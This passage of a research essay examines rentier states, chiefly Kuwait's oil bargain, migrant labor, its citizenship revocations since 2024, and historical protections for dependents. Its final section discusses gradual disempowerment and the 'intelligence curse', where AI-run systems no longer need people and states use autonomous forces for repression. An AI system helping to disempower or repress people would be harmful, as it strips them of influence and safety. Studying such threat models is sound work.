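The economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani applied the idea to Arab oil producers in *The Rentier State* (1987). In Beblawi's definition, a rentier state's income comes mostly from abroad and goes directly to the government, and only a few people work to produce it. Unlike Olson's stationary bandit, such a government hardly needs productive subjects and mainly has to decide who gets the money.

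Kuwait's rulers once needed their subjects' money. Around 1910 several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain to protest new taxes, and Sheikh Mubarak gave way to get them back. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that after oil money arrived, the merchants gave up most of their political influence in return for a share of it. They had little choice, since a ruler who didn't need their taxes had much less to fear if they left.

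Most employed Kuwaitis now work for the government. They pay no tax on their wages, and the state gives them free health care and schooling, cheap electricity and help with housing. The other Gulf monarchies offer a similar bargain, though Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain, which have less oil and gas income per citizen, are less generous. Many of the government jobs produce little, but they give the state a respectable way to distribute oil money every month.

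### Migrant workers and the UAE's 2011 reform

At a hearing in August 2026, a member of a UN committee on racial discrimination said that Kuwait had about 3.2 million migrant workers, who made up around 70 percent of its population and 85 percent of its labor force (UN Geneva, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination*, 2026). Under the kafala sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay in the country depends on one employer. Committee members said that migrants in Kuwait still needed their employer's approval to change jobs and, since July 2025, to leave the country. Kuwait reportedly deported around 40,000 migrants in 2025.

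Kuwait's delegation replied that the country did not impose kafala, and that workers could change employers without permission if there was a dispute or the employer broke the contract. It said 27,100 workers had used their right to change employers, which is fewer than one in 100 of the migrants there. A year earlier, Kuwait had accepted a UN recommendation to repeal kafala (Human Rights Watch 2025).

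The UAE loosened the same system in January 2011, and Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015) measured the effects in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*. Migrants, most of them from South Asia, made up 96 percent of the private workforce. Before that, a worker whose three-year contract ran out could renew it or ask his employer for written permission to join another firm. Without a renewal or permission, he had to leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged large fees for the permission. After the reform, workers no longer needed permission once their contract had expired, but they still needed it to change employers mid-contract.

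The researchers matched the labor ministry's contract records with monthly pay records from a large payroll company and compared what happened when contracts expired before and after the reform. Workers had signed these contracts three years earlier, so whether a contract ended just before or just after January 2011 was mostly luck. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with false expiry dates and found no such effects.

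Workers whose contracts expired after the reform earned over 10 percent more in real terms. More of them stayed with their old employer, mainly because fewer went home. The monthly chance of leaving the UAE at the end of a contract fell by about 4 percentage points. The monthly rate of moving to another employer more than doubled but stayed below 1 percent. Pay rose even though few workers changed jobs, which suggests that employers were responding to the possibility that workers would move to a competitor.

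Naidu and colleagues estimate that firms had been paying these workers about 56 percent of what an additional worker added to output, and that the reform raised this to as much as 73 percent. In the textbook model of an employer with power over wages, the share is

ε / (1 + ε)

where ε is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. A share of 56 percent corresponds to an ε of about 1.3, and a share of 73 percent to about 2.7. When workers can go elsewhere, a firm that underpays them loses more of them. The estimated shares depend on the researchers' model, so they are less certain than the rise in pay.

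People who had not yet migrated did worse. Firms with more contracts expiring after the reform hired fewer new workers from abroad and gave them lower starting pay. The hiring result is less certain than the pay result because it varies more with which firms are included. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, quotes Wang on the trade-off between how open a country is to immigrants and how it treats them after they arrive.

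The jobs are valuable even on bad terms. In a later experiment, reported in *The Benefits and Costs of Guest Worker Programs*, Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2023) worked with construction companies to assign UAE job offers at random among several thousand job seekers in India. Those who got an offer earned 30 percent more. The economist Glen Weyl has argued that such gains justify the Gulf's restrictions on migrants. But the 2011 reform shows that employers were taking a good deal of what migrants produced because the law let them.

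The Gulf economies depend on migrants as a group, but an employer who loses one laborer can usually recruit another. Even a large, skilled group can be replaced. After Iraq's occupation of Kuwait ended in 1991, Kuwait forced out hundreds of thousands of Palestinians because the Palestinian leadership had sided with Saddam Hussein. Many of them had worked in Kuwait's schools and offices, and other migrants took over their jobs.

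Military service did not protect Kuwait's Bidoon either. The Bidoon are stateless people, many from tribes that lived in the region before it had borders. Near East University's *Stateless In Kuwait* cites estimates that they made up around 80 percent of the armed forces in the 1970s and 1980s. The state at first gave them most of the rights of citizens, but restricted those rights in the 1980s and after the Iraqi invasion because it doubted their loyalty. Because these people were useful, Gulf rulers had a reason to have them in the country, but very little reason to treat them well or to keep any particular group of them.

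### Kuwait's withdrawal of citizenship

Since March 2024, Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, so even citizens can lose the benefits of the bargain. The fullest account is New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. Kuwait's 1959 nationality law distinguished citizens "by origin", whose families had settled there before 1920, from naturalized citizens, who had fewer political rights. Townspeople could often prove their origins with deeds and birth certificates, but Bedouin herders seldom could.

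Kuwait was unusual in the Gulf because its elected parliament had real power. Parliament could question ministers, and a new crown prince needed its approval. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, a prince who hoped to rule, had large numbers of Bedouins registered as citizens by origin so that they could vote for his supporters. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. A 1994 law gave full political rights to the children of naturalized citizens. Bedouins later became the main part of the opposition.

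Sheikh Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah became emir in December 2023 and complained about the "citizenship issue" in his first speech to parliament. He dissolved parliament in February 2024, and the withdrawals of citizenship began in March. Voters elected a new parliament in April, but he dissolved it on May 10, before it had met, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The number of withdrawals began to grow rapidly that October. One scholar in Jadaliyya's roundtable *Denaturalization in Kuwait* thinks a sitting parliament would probably have questioned the interior minister about the campaign. Questioning might not have stopped the campaign, since some members of past parliaments had wanted withdrawals too.

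The Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that tracks decrees in Kuwait's official gazette, had counted 71,059 revocations of citizenship by April 15, 2026, or 4.6 percent of the country's 1.545 million citizens. Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues 6 Decrees Revoking Citizenship from 1,266, Including Dependents* (2026) reported another batch in late April, and The National reported one of 2,192 in June. Another 415 people, including a billionaire, lost their citizenship in October, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported the most recent batch on December 6. These four batches bring the total to nearly 75,000, or about 4.9 percent of citizens, not counting smaller batches in between.

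When a decree strips a named person of citizenship, relatives who got theirs through that person usually lose it too. Kuwait's interior minister gave a figure of close to 50,000 in August 2025, and the government stopped regularly publishing totals the next month. A Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that the real number might be 250,000 to 300,000, or nearly one citizen in five. Nobody can check this estimate, because the decrees do not list dependents.

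The government says it is revoking the citizenship of people who obtained it by fraud or who hold a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. Fraud did happen, and New Lines Magazine describes a stateless shepherd who gave an official three sheep and received citizenship under another man's name. But most people who lost their citizenship had acquired it legally. Foreign women who had married Kuwaitis accounted for 31,703 cases in two months, from December 2024 to February 2025. Many had given up their original nationality to become Kuwaiti, as the law required.

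Kuwait also withdrew citizenship from people it had naturalized for their services to the country, including a famous singer and the goalkeeper of its 1982 World Cup team. In April 2026 the government began targeting the children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers. It has also used withdrawals against critics. A July 2026 decree named five activists living in exile, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026).

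Kuwait told the UN committee that people who lost their citizenship returned to their previous nationality, and that it continued to provide basic services to those who could not. It said they could keep working and receive pensions and schooling. Human rights groups have documented cases in which the state deported people in handcuffs, froze their bank accounts or denied them schooling and health care (bne IntelliNews, *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*, 2026). One mother of a disabled child told New Lines Magazine that she had depended on a state allowance for widows and housewives and might no longer be able to pay her rent. Kuwait may keep its promise to many families, but their benefits are now at the interior ministry's discretion. The minister said that women who had married Kuwaitis would get their benefits back only if they had a clean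 security file.

Citizens cannot challenge these decisions in court. Decree-Law 52, published on April 13, 2026, makes all nationality decisions acts of sovereignty that judges may not review, according to Arab Times' *Revised law redefines who qualifies as Kuwaiti citizen* (2026). Kuwaiti courts had long treated them that way, so the decree mainly settled a question that some people still hoped to contest. It also repealed the 1994 law, so the children of naturalized citizens were again classed as naturalized. In August another decree barred all naturalized citizens from voting, although no parliament was sitting and the government had not called an election (IMI Daily, *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office*).

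Outside review has had no visible effect so far. The UN committee urged Kuwait to stop withdrawing citizenship without proper assessment and transparent procedures, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026), but the October batch of withdrawals followed within weeks. However, the government restored citizenship to several opponents between 2017 and 2023, according to The New Arab's *Who truly belongs?* (2026), and some of those affected now hope that the next emir will do the same.

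Critics disagree about the motive. bne IntelliNews suggests that the state is short of money and wants fewer people to share its benefits. This makes some sense in a rentier state. If a government divides a fixed oil income equally, removing one citizen in 20 raises everyone else's share by about 5 percent, and removing one in five raises it by 25 percent. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, cut off much of Kuwait's oil exports, but the campaign had started two years earlier. The savings would also be small if the government kept its promise to continue pensions and services.

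A political motive fits the timing and the choice of targets better. Bedouins had gained full citizenship when a prince needed their votes, but votes no longer mattered by the time the government began withdrawing citizenship en masse. Claire Beaugrand, a scholar in the Jadaliyya roundtable, argues that Kuwait's emir wants to return to a smaller citizenry and reverse the rise of groups that had used parliament to demand a larger share of the oil money. That aim doesn't explain why he would target a singer or a retired goalkeeper. Nativism probably matters too, since the emir has spoken of returning the country to its native people, free of "impurities".

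### Whether oil prevents democracy

The emir could close parliament without losing revenue, whereas Edward I of England had to bargain with his parliament to get a tax. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross looked for a wider pattern in data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and region. He also found some evidence for three explanations: oil lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for larger security forces, and it brings wealth without the changes in education and work that often accompany democracy.

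Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil countries may differ from others for reasons unrelated to oil. The Gulf states had hereditary rulers long before they had oil. Using data going back to 1800, they followed each country over time to test whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and some of their tests suggested the opposite.

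Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980. Their answer is reasonable, since rulers can only spend money they receive, but it rests on a shorter period in which many other things changed. The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is better than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

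Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse, an idea that some writers on AI have adapted as the "intelligence curse". It adopted its constitution in 1814, had parliamentary government from 1884 and gave all adults the vote in 1913. When companies found its first large oil field in 1969, voters could already dismiss a government that wasted or stole the oil money. The state taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts its oil income into a fund. Under a rule from 2001, governments should on average spend only the fund's expected real return, now set at 3 percent a year.

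Norwegians also still pay high taxes on their work, so their government needs them in a way that Kuwait's does not need Kuwaitis. Norway therefore isn't evidence that good institutions would survive if people became economically useless. It does show that the order matters, because Norwegians already controlled their government when the oil money arrived and didn't have to win that control from a ruler who could manage without them.

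### Why Gulf rulers pay for citizens they do not need

A state with fewer citizens can afford to spend more on each of them. With $50 billion a year, it can spend $50,000 on each of a million people but only $2,500 on each of 20 million. This helps explain why Kuwaitis get more than Saudis, but not why rulers share the money at all. Equatorial Guinea also had a small population and a great deal of oil, but the ruling family and its allies took much of the income and most people stayed poor.

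Fear of revolt is one reason Gulf rulers share oil revenue with citizens, and they would have less reason to share it if they could always rely on force. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. The official occasion was a set of national anniversaries, but the gifts also came at a time when they could help prevent unrest. Bahrain's rulers, who had less money, crushed their protests with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces.

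Citizens can also be politically useful even when the economy does not need them. Members of large ruling families compete for power, and a prince might court ordinary people to get ahead of a rival, as the example of Jaber al-Ali illustrates. Citizens are useful in this way only while their support affects who rules.

The ruling families also present the oil as a national inheritance that they manage for their people. Many rulers probably believe this, and letting citizens go hungry would embarrass them. But sharing the money has mostly helped these families keep their thrones, so it is hard to tell how much the belief would protect citizens if acting on it became expensive. When oil prices fell after 2014, Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut fuel subsidies and introduced a sales tax, but they did not abandon the bargain. Kuwait's campaign suggests that a ruler can keep believing in a duty to the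 nation while changing his mind about who belongs to it.

Foreign protection has at times made Kuwait's ruling family less dependent on its citizens and at times more so. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, so the family did not have to rely on its own people to recover the country. But it needed to look legitimate abroad, and opposition leaders made their support conditional on the return of parliament, which the emir had closed in 1986. Kuwait held elections again in 1992. When the current emir closed parliament in 2024, Kuwait's allies hardly objected.

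The 2026 war was a small test of how much the Kuwaiti government's conduct depends on danger. When Iranian missiles and drones began to hit Kuwait, the government stopped its weekly announcements of lost citizenship and softened its language. Within days of the April ceasefire, it took citizenship from 2,182 people. In the eighteenth century, the third Duke of Argyll also offered his tenants better terms when he expected a war.

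## Which supports held and which failed across the cases

Protection lasted best in Prussia, in India's princely states and, for most citizens, in the Gulf monarchies, but no single support was clearly at work in all three. In the table below, a support counts as hollow if it existed in law or words but did little for dependents once the ruler wanted something else. A belief counts as untested if following it also served the ruler's interests. For the Highlands, Prussia and Mecklenburg, the ruler is the landlord, so a king who restrained landlords counts as an overseer. Three cases have two rows each because groups within them fared differently.

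| Dependents | Usefulness | Rulers' competition | External oversight | Legal standing | Exit option | Binding ideology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in medieval Europe | Present, then fell | Present | Hollow | Hollow | Hollow | Hollow outside Rome | Massacres and expulsions, survival in Rome |
| Highland tenants | Present, then fell | Absent | Absent until 1883 | Absent until 1886 | Hollow | Mostly hollow | Mass evictions, then security for remaining crofters |
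| Villagers in New Spain | Present | Present | Absent | Present until 1820 | Absent | Present, untested | Weaker protection after 1700, land losses after independence |
| Peasants in Prussia | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent until 1810 | Present, untested | Most larger farms survived |
| Peasants in Mecklenburg | Present, as laborers | Hollow | Hollow | Absent | Hollow | Absent | Most farms on noble estates disappeared |
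| People in League mandates | Present in places | Absent | Hollow | Absent | Absent | Hollow | Little redress, independence mostly decades later |
| Subjects of Indian princes | Present | Absent | Present | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably more schools and clinics than under British rule |
| Asylum patients | Mostly absent | Absent | Mostly hollow | Absent, except in Alabama from 1971 | Absent | Mostly hollow | Neglect, mass killing in Germany, slow repair in Alabama |
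| Gulf citizens | Mostly absent | Present within ruling families | Hollow | Absent in Kuwaiti citizenship cases | Unclear | Present, untested | Generous support, but about one Kuwaiti in 20 lost citizenship |
| Gulf migrant workers | Present | Absent | Hollow | Unclear | Hollow, better in the UAE after 2011 | Absent | Work on poor terms, easy removal |

### Usefulness and replaceability

When dependents were useful, rulers had a reason to keep them but often no reason to treat them well. Henry III could drain England's Jews of their wealth, and UAE firms could underpay migrants, because both groups were valuable and could not easily leave. We can conclude only that rulers were usually reluctant to lose people they needed and could not replace.

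Several rulers abandoned people who were as productive as ever, because something else had become more valuable. Highland chiefs found sheep farmers who paid more, Edward I found a parliament that would vote him taxes, and Kuwait found other migrants to do the Palestinians' jobs. Mecklenburg's lords kept many of the same people as laborers but took away their farms. A ruler can therefore still need a group's work and end the arrangement that gave the group some security.

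The German Reformation, which began in 1517, allows a larger test of replaceability because it exposed Jewish lenders in Protestant cities to Christian competitors. Becker and Pascali recorded whether each of 1,298 cities killed or expelled Jews in each of the two centuries before the Reformation and the two centuries after it. After the Reformation, the chance that a city did so in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, a large increase given an average of 13 percent.

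The shift came largely from cities where Jews had been moneylenders. It was also greater under Calvinist rulers, although John Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Martin Luther and more tolerant of interest. Both patterns suggest that competition in moneylending mattered, and not just the hatred of Luther, who called on rulers to burn synagogues and expel Jews. Becker and Pascali have no direct record of how quickly Christians took over the lending, but by 1882 Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant parts of Prussia than in Catholic parts.

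### Trade that nobody could copy or seize

If replaceable people are in danger, people who provide something nobody else can should be safer. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, tested this in South Asia, where Muslim traders dominated shipping to the Middle East from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca created a huge textile market that non-Muslims could not enter. Hindu merchants could not build a rival network of that size, and nobody could seize one by force. Overland trade was easier to copy because local merchants could divide a long route into short stages and take over each one.

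Muslim traders also shared the gains. Any Muslim could join the trade by following the pilgrims, so traders competed with one another and Hindus got better terms. In 1528 a Muslim cleric wrote that chieftains on India's southwest coast "abstained from all oppression" of Muslims, who were less than a tenth of the people there.

Jha identified 59 towns that had been medieval trading ports. About 10 percent of them had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot between 1850 and 1950, compared with about 40 percent of other towns. Among the 248 towns with complete data, ports had about a fifth as many riots as otherwise similar towns. By then Europeans had controlled the overseas trade for around two centuries. Between 1950 and 1995, the ports still had about half as many riots. They had fewer even though they were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which usually goes with more violence.

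Traders might have chosen towns that were already peaceful. To check, Jha used inlets on the medieval coastline, which attracted ships but had no obvious connection to how well neighbors got along. The results pointed the same way, but many were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Other comparisons are more convincing. Thirteen of the ports had silted up and lost their shipping by 1901, yet they were about as peaceful as the other ports, so continuing trade cannot explain the difference. Ports of the colonial period were no more peaceful than other towns. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy Muslim networks, had somewhat more riots than similar towns. Towns where the Mughal emperors had minted coins had about twice as many, probably because Hindu and Muslim craftsmen there had competed for the same rich customers.

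Jha thinks the peace outlasted the trade because people in the ports had built institutions to protect it. Surat, for example, has joint business associations, and the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, pay for clinics that also serve non-Muslims. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, had about the same share of Muslims but had grown rich on the patronage of Muslim rulers. In 2002 it had 24 days of rioting, which killed more than 324 people, while the violence in Surat was less severe. The ports' advantage was greatest where politicians had little reason to protect Muslims, so local institutions seem to have partly made up for the lack of a reliable protector.

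The study measures violence between neighbors, so it is only indirect evidence about how rulers treat dependents. It also shows that being hard to replace is not enough to keep a group safe. Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in East Africa had networks that outsiders could not easily copy, but the traders ran these networks through family and community ties and kept much of the profit, which made them targets. Jha suggests that paying local rulers for protection could make things worse, because a ruler who sells protection gains from letting an occasional attack happen. Even the Muslim traders' advantage ended after the Portuguese found their own sea route to India in 1498.

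### When rival rulers helped

Competition between rulers helped dependents who could move to a ruler who offered better terms. Around 1910 Kuwait's sheikh backed down on taxes because his pearl merchants had moved to Bahrain. Competition also helped dependents who stayed, if one rival was strong enough and willing to hold off the others. The Spanish crown and its settlers fought over the same villagers, and the crown gave the villagers a court partly to weaken the settlers.

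Competition between rulers was more dangerous for dependents when no ruler was clearly in charge. During the Black Death, German Jews suffered more where several rulers claimed the right to tax them. Finley and Koyama cite similar evidence from seventeenth-century France, where witch trials were more intense in places with fragmented legal authority. However, divided authority did not always make Jews less safe, since Doten-Snitker found that expulsions were less common where more rulers shared power.

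### Who enforced oversight and legal rights

Oversight without a penalty was sometimes enough to stop abuses that the ruler could easily give up. England's lunacy commissioners helped reduce the use of straps and straitjackets, and criticism in Geneva led Belgium to send some food to Rwanda. But such oversight did not make a ruler in any of the cases return valuable land or pay for decent care year after year.

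Bishop von Galen's sermon against the asylum killings is only a partial exception, because Hitler probably feared losing public support, which was a kind of penalty. When doctors killed patients less visibly, public anger did not stop them.

Legal standing worked when someone stronger than the defendant backed the court. The Spanish crown enforced villagers' claims because it wanted their tribute, and Prussia's kings restrained landlords because they wanted taxpayers and recruits. Parliament protected the crofters after they had become voters and made evictions expensive to police. In Alabama, a federal judge with life tenure could take control of the hospitals from the state. Nauru got money from Australia because Australia had already agreed to let the World Court judge such disputes.

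The courts did much less against a ruler who was supreme and had not agreed to obey them. English Jews could sue their debtors but could not stop the king from taxing Jews, and Kuwaitis cannot challenge the loss of their citizenship. Even when legal standing worked, as in Alabama, it could take decades.

### How far exit and belief could go

Exit never worked without a destination that would accept the dependents. The Ottoman Empire and Poland saved many Jews by admitting them. Many foreign women who lost their Kuwaiti citizenship, however, had already given up their original nationality. A willing destination was not enough if the ruler could block the way, as Henry III did, or make the journey more expensive, as Parliament did for Highlanders in 1803.

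Being able to leave improved dependents' terms only while someone still wanted them to stay, as UAE employers did after the 2011 reform. When the ruler no longer wanted them, leaving could at best save them from harm.

Binding ideology sustained protection after self-interest had gone, but for very different lengths of time. Norman MacLeod fed his tenants on Skye during the potato famine until his money ran out. The popes let Jews stay in Rome after closing their loan banks in 1682, and Jews were still there when papal rule over the city ended in 1870. Keeping a poor community in a ghetto cost the popes little, and the Church taught the same doctrine to each new pope. Feeding the tenants cost MacLeod far more and depended on his fortune alone. An ideology seems to last longest when acting on it costs little and an institution passes it on.

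### A rough ranking

Ranked by how much they protected people and for how long, legal standing and oversight come first, provided a strong enforcer backs them. They protected dependents from rulers who would have gained by harming them. Usefulness comes second, if the dependents are hard to replace. This protection lasted for centuries in some places, but new technology or a new source of revenue could end it within a few years.

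Rulers' belief in a duty to protect ranks third because of the popes' record in Rome, though most rulers who professed such a duty dropped it when it became burdensome. Dependents' ability to leave ranks fourth because it saved many lives, but usually after protection had failed. Competition among rulers did harm about as often as good, and oversight without penalties ranks last.

Legal standing and oversight would rank lower if the dependents had not been useful to the enforcers, because the enforcers in New Spain and Prussia acted largely for taxes and soldiers. Among the cases of legal standing, only the crofters, the Alabama patients and the Nauruans are evidence that an enforcer will protect people whose work it doesn't need. In all three, the defendants or the enforcers belonged to countries with elected governments.

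### Pensioners and disabled people in democracies

Today's democracies support millions of people who will never work again, as well as people with severe disabilities who have never been able to work. This support is the best counterexample to the idea that governments protect people only while they are useful. These people can usually vote, so they are not dependents in the full sense. But they are a minority, and the working majority could vote to stop paying for them.

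The evidence for the obvious explanation, votes, is weaker than we might expect. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and did not find the differences in redistribution that theories of voting predict. *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), by the same economists, also looked closely at countries in South America and southern Europe. It found that pension policy depended on economic and demographic conditions, and that democracy had little separate effect.

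These studies are about government policy, and a government can pay pensions while abusing other people. Nazi Germany kept paying old-age pensions while its doctors murdered asylum patients. Votes may therefore matter more for whether a government kills or robs people than for how much it pays the old.

Kinship might also explain why dictatorships pay pensions, since their workers and officials have parents too. Mulligan (2010) suggested in a newspaper column that families who think a grandfather should live better than his grandchildren would not support a government that tried to reverse this. But kinship did not reliably protect disabled people in Germany, as the survey of Saxon parents in the 1920s suggested.

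Old people may also gain political influence because they do not work. In *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin model politics as a contest in which lobbying takes time. A worker who earns $200 a day loses $200 by spending a day lobbying, while a retired person loses no wages. People who are too ill to lobby cannot use this advantage, so many severely disabled people depend on relatives or charities to lobby for them.

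Pensioners can also say they earned their benefits by working and paying taxes, but most public pension systems pay today's pensions from today's taxes. Past contributions are therefore a claim on other people's future income, and someone has to enforce that claim. Nobody enforced similar claims for Highlanders who had fought in Britain's wars or for the stateless Bidoon who had served in Kuwait's army. Past contributions also cannot explain why democracies support people disabled since birth.

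Some of the original reasons for pensions had little to do with gratitude. According to *The Overextended Retirement State*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors less government spending, one aim in the United States during the Great Depression was to move less productive older workers out of jobs. Politicians also hoped that pensioners' spending would help the economy recover. These reasons for paying people not to work would weaken once jobs were plentiful again.

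Rules that cover everyone may last longer. In 1998 Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that countries redistribute more when they tax everyone to provide benefits for everyone than when they take from the rich to help only the poor. Later studies did not confirm this. Jacques and Noël reply that the theory was sound but researchers had tested it badly. Even if the effect on redistribution is uncertain, a general pension would be hard to abolish because most voters receive it, have parents who do, or expect to receive it later. Alabama's legislators could neglect Bryce Hospital because few voters expected to live there.

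General rules do not always help the weak, though. When Spain gave Indigenous people the same legal status as everyone else, they lost the special court that had made it affordable to sue. A general rule protects people better if it gives everyone a benefit directly, such as a pension or medical care, than if it only gives everyone the right to sue at their own expense.

Most pensioners have votes, families, past contributions and a general program to protect them. People with severe disabilities have fewer of these protections, and governments have often treated them worse. Democracies show that people can be safe without doing useful work, but democratic governments still need the work of most other citizens, including the relatives of those who don't work. Kuwait comes closer to showing what happens when a government hardly needs its citizens' work. It has paid most of them generously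 for decades, but it has also been able to expel tens of thousands from the arrangement.

### Why the ranking is uncertain

Each of the six supports can be present or absent, which makes 64 possible combinations, but the table has only ten rows. The supports also tended to appear or disappear together. Prussian peasants had a strong king, royal courts and farms that paid taxes, so we cannot tell how they would have fared with only one of these. The cases were chosen for their contrasts, so they probably make the differences between supports look sharper than they usually are.

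The surviving records are another source of bias, because evictions and expulsions leave decrees, court cases and lists of victims, while a landlord who keeps his tenants may leave only a rent book. Most of the German cities that Doten-Snitker studied never expelled their Jews. Whatever prevented expulsion there is much harder to see, and it could have been a support that ranks low here, such as belief.

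Some of the marks in the table also rely on hindsight. If a promise is judged hollow because the ruler later broke it, the broken promise can't also be evidence that hollow promises fail. The studies of Indian ports and German cities avoid this problem because they measured trade and religion separately from violence, and they cover far more places. But they mainly test whether being hard to replace protects people, so the evidence for that support is stronger than the evidence for the exact order of the other five.

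## What would still protect people if AI-run systems did not need them

Every ruler in the seven cases needed somebody's cooperation. The T4 office needed doctors to mark its forms, Highland landlords needed sheriff's officers to serve their writs, and Kuwait's government needs migrants to do most of the country's work. An AI-run system might not need any people. No ruler has ever been in that position, so the historical evidence applies only indirectly.

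### Four things rulers get from people

People provide rulers with labor, soldiers and police, administration, and consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states treat people fairly well largely because they depend on people for such things. AI could replace some of these contributions much sooner than others.

By late 2026, AI had gone furthest in replacing labor, but it was still far from replacing all of it. That November, OpenAI estimated that its AI agents had completed 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met its standard for employees on any task. In August, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs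 most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police restrain a government because it must avoid antagonizing them or doing too much harm to the people they come from, and because individuals among them can refuse orders. People still staffed every army and police force in 2026. But DefenseScoop reported in December that the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs, and wanted it running by October 2027. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva had agreed in November to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

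In administration, AI mostly gave advice and drafted documents, while people still passed laws and decided court cases. AI's mistakes were one reason not to rely on it. In a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, 14 percent of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date, NPR reported.

Consent had changed least. Governments still needed most people to obey the law and pay taxes without being forced, and voters could still affect AI policy. When AI stocks fell sharply in November 2026, Reuters reported that one worry among investors was that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

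### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if every AI does what its owner asks. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has depended on human work and thought.

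If AI does most of the work, both reasons weaken. People without wages have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what they want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to faster competitors, and a government that does the same may fall behind its rivals.

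Fixing the problem in one place can make it worse elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again. But their income now comes from a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little influence, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

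Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in 2025, comparing AI to oil. They argue that a government or company that earns its money from AI gets no return on schools, wages or welfare, so it will stop paying for them. They call this the intelligence curse and expect it to be stronger than the curse that affects some oil states, because oil states still need people to move the oil and staff the army and bureaucracy. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

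They think a country can avoid the curse if its institutions are strong enough to share the money, as Norway's are, or if its economy keeps human work at its center. They accept that fear of revolt led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states, but they don't expect that fear to restrain rulers with AI. Such rulers could spot threats early and put down uprisings with autonomous drones, and a ruler who has bought off the public can always go back to repression.

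The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of this but doubts that representation comes from taxation. He alludes to Mitt Romney's 2012 remarks about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax, and who could still vote. In his view, people have influence because they can strike, rebel or vote, and because the system needs them alive to do its work.

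The earlier cases give some support to both sides. Edward I made concessions to get taxes, while the crofters won security mainly through votes and protest. If Mowshowitz is right, automated police and armies would endanger people more than a change in where taxes come from. His doubt therefore changes which of the four losses we should worry about most, but it doesn't make the overall argument less worrying.

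David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that people's ability to protest could lead to repression. Governments can tolerate demonstrations when most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do and AI to help them organize, he thinks a state that allowed protest on today's terms would collapse. Governments would also no longer need to let people move around freely to get to work. The danger may therefore be greatest when people are no longer useful but can still make trouble.

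The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, is not convinced and questions whether humans were ever in control. He argues that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to rob one person. He expects AIs to be just as divided, with those in China and America unlikely to collude, so checks and balances would continue.

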